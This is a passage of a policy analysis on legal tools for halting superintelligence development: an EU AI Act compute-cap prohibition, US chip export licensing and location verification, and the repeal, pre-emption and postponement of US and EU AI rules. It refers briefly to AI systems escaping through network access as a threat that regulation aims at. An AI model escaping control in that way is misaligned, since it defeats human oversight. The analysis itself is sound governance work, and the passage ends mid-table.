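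Escape is easier to recognise because an inspector could check a system's connections. ControlAI would forbid systems that can reach external networks, even with permission, if the regulator considers the degree or scope of that access unsafe. Many ordinary AI agents need internet access to work, so whether they were allowed would depend on the regulator's judgement.

DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, both exceed the MIRI draft's compute cap of 10^24, though neither is a superintelligence. The cap can also be too permissive, because more efficient methods let developers build a more capable model without exceeding it.

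Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. They choose a low cap on training because setting it too high could be disastrous, and they let the parties change it later. A cap written into Article 5 would be slow to change. The Omnibus took 378 days from the Commission's proposal to the start of the nudification ban. If replacing a cap took as long, the old cap would be about three times weaker by the time the new one took effect, at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume.

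A law could forbid training AI with the intent to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, which many AI companies openly say is their goal, but a company could evade the ban by changing its stated aim. If two companies carried out identical training runs, one to create superintelligence and the other to create "a better assistant", only the first would break the law. The AI Act's concept of intended purpose has this weakness because it depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

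The Omnibus adds a second test for image generators, whether the forbidden result is foreseeable and reproducible. A superintelligence ban could not require reproducibility before the first superintelligence exists. Under MIRI's draft, breaching the compute limits creates a presumption of a forbidden aim. European human rights law allows presumptions against a defendant within reasonable limits, so an EU version would probably have to let the developer rebut it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention similarly combines purpose with quantity, since it forbids biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

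A compute cap is the easiest of the four to check before training starts, so it should probably be the main rule. Named capabilities would cover smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. The comparison with humans is useful mainly for explaining the purpose of the ban, which would help judges interpret the rest.

### What a new item would have to say

In plain words, a new item and the changes that go with it could read as follows:

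1. Nobody may train, sell, put into service or use a general-purpose AI model whose training exceeds a fixed amount of compute, or a model of any size that has a capability listed in an annex.
2. The ban covers research, testing, internal use and training for export.
3. People may keep using models that existed before a set date unless they have a listed capability, but nobody may train them much further.
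4. The Commission may lower the compute cap or add capabilities to the annex. Only Parliament and the Council may relax them.
5. The AI Office may order a training run to stop while it investigates.
6. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for every company, whatever its size.

The third clause is necessary because Article 5 applies to systems already on the market. Without it, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would make many popular chatbots illegal as soon as it took effect.

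The ban would also need a way to end. *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. A court could hardly measure either condition, so Parliament and the Council would have to decide when to lift the ban.

EU law limits what such an item could do. The Omnibus is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures for the internal market but gives no general power to ban dangerous things. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a tobacco advertising ban because much of it did little for trade between member states. Legislators could argue that a single EU ban would prevent 27 conflicting national ones, and REACH restrictions on manufacture have the same legal basis. The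 argument would be weakest for a model that its developer never intends to sell.

The fourth clause might also face a legal challenge, since under the Treaty the Commission can change only the non-essential parts of a law, and a company could argue that the compute cap is essential. It would be safer to let the Commission tighten the cap but not loosen it, within a range set by Parliament and the Council. Prison sentences, which the Sanders-Casar bill includes, would depend on national criminal law or a separate EU directive. The item could keep a model trained in Texas off the European market but could not stop the training.

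### Defence and national security

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption applies to private contractors as well as armies. According to DLA Piper (2025), the exceptions in Article 2 also apply to the prohibited practices. In its annual review, the Commission similarly treated military uses of AI as a matter for the member states.

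Suppose a European defence ministry pays a company to train a model with 10^27 FLOP exclusively for military planning. The new item would not apply, even though the run would use a thousand times the compute MIRI's cap allows. If the company later sold a civilian version, the Act would cover that version, but the military model would remain exempt. This gap is serious because a government that fears its rivals might be the last developer willing to stop.

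Parliament and the Council could try to make an exception to Article 2(3) for superintelligence, but the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. However, the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a government can't avoid EU law simply by invoking national security when it orders telecoms companies to hand over data. An EU ban might therefore cover some private contractors, but probably not a ministry's own laboratory. Each of the 27 states would have to bind its own armed forces, either by national law or by joining an international agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop chemical weapons as well as use them.

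### Proposals so far

Nobody appears to have formally proposed adding superintelligence to Article 5's prohibited practices. The Commission's review describes the main suggestions it received, on matters such as emotion recognition, addictive design, scams and deepfakes. It mentions none on superintelligence, but it does not list every response.

Politicians have shown some interest. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes a discussion in which the campaign group's chief executive argued that the AI Act was not designed for the race to superintelligence. One member of the European Parliament thanked him for sharing his worries, but another wanted to work with the AI companies' chief executives. Outside the EU, British lawmakers have sought a ban on developing superintelligent AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI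 is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

Only the Commission can formally introduce such a bill. Parliament can ask it to, or Parliament and the Council can add the measure to a suitable bill already before them, as they did with nudification. The Commission could consider the summer's escapes in its second annual review, due in 2026, since they all happened after the period the first review covered.

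## Chip export licensing as a form of compute licensing

A cap on training compute is easier to enforce if nobody can assemble a large cluster of AI chips without permission. The United States already requires permission to supply such chips to buyers in China and many other countries. Officials can refuse, attach conditions or limit the quantity, and they decide before the buyer receives the chips. No other existing rule gives an authority as much control over the means of frontier training. But the requirement applies only to exports, so an American company can buy as many chips as it can afford.

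### From control list to licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A sale goes through these steps:

1. The seller checks whether the product is on the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive goods by their technical features. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them.
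2. The seller checks the destination and who owns the buyer.
3. The seller looks for a licence exception, which allows certain sales without an application.
4. If no exception applies, the seller applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.
5. Officials follow a review policy set for that kind of sale. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless there is a strong reason to agree. Under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits.
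6. If they approve, the seller ships the chips under any conditions in the licence and keeps records for five years. Officials may later check how the buyer uses the chips.

US chip export rules depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply these items to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in Germany. US law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia chips manufactured in Taiwan.

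BIS measures a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. A second category starts at 2,400, again with lower limits for dense chips.

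Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay just below these limits. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. For training, it is about 6.7 times slower than an H100, but a buyer can make up for that by using more chips. The thresholds apply to each chip rather than to the whole order, so at first a Chinese company could buy any number of H20s without a licence.

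### From training runs to chips

The earlier examples assumed that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, which is close to its maximum. In real training runs, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is more typical. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 useful operations in that time. Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the number of chips it needs:

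| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Servers with eight chips each | Cost of chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 1 | $90,000 |
| 10^24 | 290 | 37 | $9 million |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 360 | $90 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 3,600 | $900 million |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 36,000 | $9 billion |

DeepSeek's V3 model provides a check on these figures. The company reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. Dividing V3's 3 × 10^24 FLOP by those chip-hours gives about 3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, slightly below the assumed rate. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips in about two months.

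Export licensing works best for the largest training runs. A cluster of 29,000 H100s uses tens of megawatts, and only a few companies can supply it. The 37 servers needed for 10^24 FLOP weigh about five tonnes, would fit in one lorry, and use about as much power as a few hundred homes. A developer willing to take 400 days could do the same work with only 73 chips. To enforce the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, a government would have to track shipments a hundredth the size of those needed for a frontier model under Californian law.

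### Controls from 2022 to 2025

BIS (2022) justified the first controls on AI chips by citing China's use of technology to modernise its military. The rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on calculation speed and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023, BIS dropped the data exchange limit and introduced simpler categories that covered both chips (Federal Register, 2023). It also extended the controls to more countries to stop China from obtaining chips through them.

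DeepSeek's cluster of H800s shows a drawback of the first rule's design. The chips were legal to export when Nvidia began selling them in 2023, and 2,048 of them were enough for a training run three times the MIRI draft's cap.

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US government tried to turn the chip controls into a worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and divided the world into three groups:

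- Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally obtain chips in those places without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under a presumption of denial.
- Each of the remaining countries received a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its cap by giving the US government security assurances.

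A company in the third group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if the seller notified BIS. A company that accepted strict security measures could apply for a much higher limit of its own, which rose each quarter to about 320,000 H100s per country in 2027. BIS set these company limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

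The diffusion rule also required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them or another model with published weights was at least as capable. BIS would normally refuse licences for destinations outside the group of allies.

The diffusion rule is the closest any government has come to the compute licensing in halt plans. BIS estimated how much computing dangerous models would need, converted the estimate into chips, and limited what each country could hold. BIS said it wanted to slow the spread of the largest clusters and most advanced model weights partly to give developers time to understand the risks of each generation of models and find safeguards, a reason that would also appeal to supporters of a halt.

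Companies never had to comply with the diffusion rule. Industry and several allied governments objected to it, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the rule, including the control on model weights, stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026. Exporters were unsure during those 18 months which parts still applied, and the May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries was a response to their questions.

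### H20 and H200 sales to China

The administration also changed its mind about selling chips to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to export the H20 there. In July it promised to grant such licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. President Trump later said he would allow sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory.

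BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 qualifies at about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

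- Chinese sales of a chip may not exceed 50% of its US sales, measured in TPP, and may not delay any American order.
- The buyer may not use the chips for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, or give remote access to anyone who would.
- The application must describe the security of the buyer's site and list any customers in China and seven other countries who will use the chips remotely.
- An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application says.
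- If the buyer rents out the chips, weights trained on them may not go to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

The last condition covers trained models as well as the equipment. Read literally, it would bar a Chinese cloud customer from publishing the weights of a model trained on these chips, because publishing would transfer the weights to everyone. But no condition requires the buyer to say how large a training run will be or what the model is for.

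BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, which a small office might be able to handle, but the quantities of chips are large. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee. If each chip were as fast as an H100, together they could train 30 models at once in 100 days, using 10^26 FLOP for each model. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026) reports that the approved customers included Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, and that some approved customers were on the Pentagon's list of companies that assist the Chinese military.

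The records described the chips as approved but not shipped. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. China had its own reason to delay because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

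Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, nearly enough to train three models with 10^26 FLOP each. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and planned no further shipments, but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

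For several months, an H200 needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to enter China. The US wanted to protect its lead, while China wanted to protect its chip industry. But a halt agreement would also need both governments to approve large quantities of chips, and officials in both now have some experience of doing so.

### Remote access to chips

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. For years, a Chinese company that could not legally buy 10,000 H100s could therefore legally rent them in another country over the internet.

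BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Networked data centres that work together are treated as a single data centre. The requirement also applies if an operator later transfers the chips to such a data centre or starts using them for this purpose. Data centres that already provide this much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

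The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might pass them on to China. US-based companies are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports the transaction.

The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The following table compares it with other limits, using the same 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip:

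| Limit | H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, unmonitored cluster | 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| ControlAI, compute licence | About 100 | 290 days | 80 years |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | 760 | 38 days | 10 years |
| Diffusion rule, small orders in one year | 1,700 | 17 days | 5 years |
| Diffusion rule, country cap | 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |

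The remote-access limit would therefore slow down a frontier developer but have little effect on runs near the MIRI draft's cap. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators. It would have trouble training one large model across them because the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data. But methods for training across separate sites are improving, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research on them.

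The rule applies when chips are exported or transferred abroad, so it probably does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas. A law could regulate remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### Smuggling and location checks

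Breaking the export rules carries much heavier penalties than breaking the state AI laws. A deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison, and a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case where smugglers exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. This is less than a fifth of the number needed to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but enough for 18 clusters that could each train a model with 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

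The total is much harder to estimate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is right, smugglers moved enough chips in a year for almost five frontier clusters, although the chips went to many buyers.

Investigations can be slow and politically difficult. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the possible diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that the remote access rule could help the Commerce Department respond to its critics.

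BIS has few people to find diverted chips. In 2025 it had only about a dozen officers abroad to check all kinds of controlled goods. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chips to have a way to verify their location, to help BIS find diverted ones. It does not appear to have passed.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in China. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. A slow answer might only mean that the network is congested, but inspectors can use it to decide where to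 look first. The chip must also sign its answer with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave another computer in Singapore to answer for it.

Nvidia has developed similar optional software that can check a chip's location. If a halt agreement required it, an owner who stopped a chip from responding to the checks would have to explain why. But a location check shows only where a chip is, so a chip in a permitted data centre in Virginia could pass while being used to train a superintelligence.

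### Licensing countries or licensing training runs

For the foreign buyers it covers, chip licensing meets the three criteria for a rule that could support a halt. It restricts development as well as release, an official makes the decision, and the official can refuse. It also acts before training starts, which neither the EU's powers over models nor China's filing procedure can do. The main weakness for a halt is the basis of the decision, as four cases illustrate:

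| Buyer and purpose | US export rules | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Texas buys 290,000 H100s to train a general model with 10^27 FLOP | No licence | Training run illegal |
| A French company with no foreign parent buys 29,000 for a model with 10^26 FLOP | Probably no licence | Training run illegal |
| A Thai hospital group buys 80 to train a model that reads scans | Licence required | Free to train it, but on chips in a monitored facility |
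| A Chinese company rents 700 in Japan for a general model | No licence for the chips if the site has no other customers from embargoed countries | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP, which the chips reach in 41 days |

Export officials would look most closely at the hospital, which is the least dangerous of the four. That focus is reasonable for a rule meant to keep China from getting chips through third countries, since a hospital in Thailand could resell them. It would make little sense for a halt, because a superintelligence built by a company in Texas would be no safer than one built abroad.

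ControlAI's compute licence would also apply to domestic data centres. The January 2026 rule already includes similar conditions for Chinese buyers, such as checks on their customers. Congress could extend these conditions to American data centres, but BIS could not do this alone, because the Export Control Reform Act covers exports and transfers abroad. Export officials now ask mainly who the buyer is, so a new law would also need to make approval depend on what the buyer intends to train and how much computing the run will use.

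The official aims also conflict with a halt, which would require American developers to stop rather than help them stay ahead. BIS describes its January rule as a way to preserve US technological superiority and leadership in AI. In a press release on remote access (BIS 2026), the agency also commits the United States to promoting American technology around the world. The release uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the mention of access to "American Super Intelligence Technology" in its title is unrelated to a ban.

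Chip licensing also weakens as other countries make their own chips. Chinese chips already dominate China's market, according to James's headline. A US licence cannot limit a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells at home. MIRI's plan to consolidate chips in declared facilities would cover these chips only if China agreed to join.

### What a halt could reuse

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips. Under the January 2025 due-diligence rule, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless an approved designer attests that it isn't or the finished chip has fewer than about 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The factory must also report certain customers to BIS. The remote-access rule made the presumption harder to overcome. A halt register could start with these records and follow each chip from the factory to its first owner,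 which would be much easier than searching for chips years later.

Licence applications state the number of chips, their speed and the buyer. To prove that it meets the 50% limit, an exporter must also tell BIS how many of the same chips it has sold in the United States. This gives the government a total for some domestic sales, but not where those chips are. Records of older chips would have larger gaps, since owners may have resold or moved them several times.

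**End-use checks.** Under a 2004 understanding, American officials can visit some Chinese buyers of controlled goods with the help of China's Ministry of Commerce. This is a modest precedent for the foreign inspections in MIRI's plan. Since 2022, if a foreign government delays a check for 60 days, BIS may put the buyer on a list that makes further exports harder. But 29,000 H100s perform 6 × 10^25 operations in 60 days, so a halt would need much faster access.

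In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines after negotiations with the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest features on chips. If these three countries agreed with Taiwan and South Korea on common records, together they could count most new AI chips outside China. The allies' objections to the diffusion rule suggest that they would want a say in setting the limits.

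Location checks on chips would help inspectors find missing clusters. Researchers have also proposed chips that record how much computing they do or stop working without a renewed permit. These would come closer to a compute cap, because an inspector could compare a chip's log with the developer's declaration. But they would need new hardware or firmware that owners can't easily tamper with, and millions of chips already sold would lack it.

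### The objection from trust

A halt needs China's cooperation, and chip controls may make that harder to obtain. For four years Washington has used them to keep Chinese developers behind American ones. If the United States now proposed to count, locate and limit chips for safety, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the aim was still to keep China behind. They could also point out that the United States has so far placed no limits on US buyers.

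Chip-location technology has already caused suspicion. In July 2025, two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that could track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied this. A verification system that only American engineers could inspect would probably raise the same suspicion, even if it worked as promised.

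Even so, export controls have not ruled out agreements between rivals. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. In 1987 the US government learned that a Toshiba subsidiary had broken these rules by selling the Soviets machine tools that could make submarines quieter. Despite the scandal, the two countries signed a treaty that December eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles, and they relied on inspections because they did not trust each other.

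The controls might also give the United States something to offer China in exchange for a halt. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. A halt agreement could similarly let China buy chips for monitored data centres, where inspectors from both sides could check that nobody exceeded the cap. Reuters describes the H200 sales as part of a licensing agreement between the two governments, so they have already negotiated over chips. But the offer loses value as Chinese companies make better chips, and Beijing's reluctance to let its companies import the H200 suggests that the offer may already be worth less than Washington assumes.

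The objection is strongest against controls that bind only one side. A rule that counted chips the same way in Texas and Shenzhen would still require China to admit inspectors, but it would be much harder to describe as an attempt to hold China back. The United States could begin by registering its own large clusters, which would give China some evidence of its intentions before either side had to stop training.

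## How well the rules have survived repeal, delay and amendment

A halt would have to outlast the government that adopts it. ControlAI wants the first phase of its plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, or five US presidential terms. A developer that expects a ban to end much sooner can keep its chips and staff and wait. Existing rules on advanced AI are a few years old, but governments have already revoked, postponed or weakened several of them. US state laws also face pre-emption, in which federal law would displace them.

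### An executive order revoked in a day

The United States came closest to a halt registry with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required companies to report:

- current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data;
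- who held the models' weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of tests in which people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier examples is right at that last threshold. Developers don't have to disclose where their chips are in the EU's notices or New York's disclosure statement, so the order went further than both in this respect. Like the EU and New York requirements, it gave officials no power to refuse a training run.

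President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office and 448 days after Biden signed it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the government, so Trump could withdraw it immediately, without a vote in Congress, a notice period or evidence that the reports were useless. Biden had been able to require the reports without Congress for the same reason.

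In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed. A finished regulation would have made the reporting duty harder to undo, because it would have needed a separate repeal.

The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the reports again while that law remains in force. But a gap of several years would make the register much less useful for a halt, because officials would have no record of models that companies trained in the meantime and would have to trace chips that owners had moved or resold.

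### Pre-emption by order and by lawsuit

State laws don't depend on who is president, but Congress can override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were seeking support for a similar measure (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed.

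President Trump then tried to achieve the same result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money from a federal broadband programme. The attorney general announced the task force on 9 January 2026 in a Department of Justice memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), criticising "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

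The task force cannot cancel a state law by itself. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes three steps: the Commerce Department refers a law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court orders the state not to enforce it. Until then, companies still have to comply.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any company had to comply with it. The act dealt mainly with bias in decisions such as hiring, and it was the only state law the December order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. Governor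 Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May, before any ruling in the case and before the original law was due to take effect on 30 June.

It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, because Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024 and Colorado had already postponed it once. Still, the federal government got much of what it wanted without winning in court, and other states have probably noticed.

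The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, an analysis by a US law firm, warns that both "could be prime targets". The government could use two main arguments:

- **Interstate commerce.** A state may not burden trade between states too heavily. However, in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.
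- **Free speech.** The government could argue that a duty to publish a safety framework forces companies to speak. This is probably the greater danger. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech. California could reply that a safety framework is closer to a product warning than to an opinion on a political controversy.

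The second argument would be weaker against a compute cap than against a disclosure law, because a cap limits what a company does without requiring it to publish anything.

The Federal Trade Commission added a third theory in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly pre-empt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. A policy statement is not binding law, so a court would not have to accept the agency's view.

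Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the federal threat, but with more targeted bills than the earlier ones that governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed.

### Pre-emption by Congress

A federal statute would threaten state laws much more than the December order does. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, but would offer more in return. According to Stan, it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic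 risks, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that calls for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

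The table applies the three approaches to rules that matter for a halt:

| State rule | June House draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's safety frameworks, in force since January 2026 | Probably blocked | Unclear, because the clause covers "new" obligations | Survive if they are more protective |
| Illinois's independent audits, due in 2028 | Probably blocked | Unclear, and at greater risk because they have not started | Survive if they are more protective |
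| A future state cap on AI that improves itself | Blocked | Probably allowed, because a cap is outside the three areas | Probably allowed |

The June draft would do the most damage to a halt because it would block state rules on development, the rules a halt needs most. A floor would be the best of the three, but judges would have to decide which of two laws is more protective, even when each is stricter in one respect. For example, a federal law might require a report within 72 hours, but only of incidents that killed someone, while a state law might allow 15 days but also cover escapes that harmed nobody.

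Congress did not pass any of these proposals before the November elections. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) had predicted this in late September. According to Broadband Breakfast, Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes a broad override less likely. Deadlock protects the state laws but also prevents Congress from adopting a national halt.

New York has prepared for federal rules more usefully. Its new AI office may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the office to withdraw this permission if the federal rule stops meeting that standard, so the state duty would return without a new vote by the state legislature. This works only if Congress has not pre-empted the state law.

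### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems have not started yet. The AI Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which also introduced the nudification ban, delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

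The duties on providers of systemic-risk models began on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The Commission's power to fine providers took effect a year later, as planned. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the delay for high-risk systems.

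One likely reason for the different treatment is that the high-risk rules needed more preparation. Europe's standards bodies had not finished the detailed technical standards that companies were waiting for, and some member states had not yet appointed an authority to enforce the rules. For systemic-risk models, the Code of Practice was ready before the duties began, and only the Commission enforces those duties. The high-risk rules also affect many more companies, so more companies wanted a delay.

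A compute cap needs few technical standards, because an inspector only has to count operations. A duty to prove a model safe would be easier to delay, because developers could reasonably ask regulators to agree on a method of proof first.

Delay can also exempt some products permanently. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, the duties generally don't apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they begin, unless its design changes significantly. A hiring system launched in 2027 could therefore be exempt from rules that would have covered it under the original timetable.

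The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. A company that had spent a year preparing for the deadline gained little over one that had put off the work in the hope of a delay, and more companies may put it off next time.

Delay would particularly weaken a compute cap. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a cap that starts 16 months late is about 4.3 times weaker than its drafters intended. A halt law could reduce this effect by starting immediately, or by lowering the cap on fixed dates even if the law starts late.

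### The RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memo, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amending bill, which repealed the original text 98 days after it became law.

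AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* and DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describe parts of the original version. The main changes were:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
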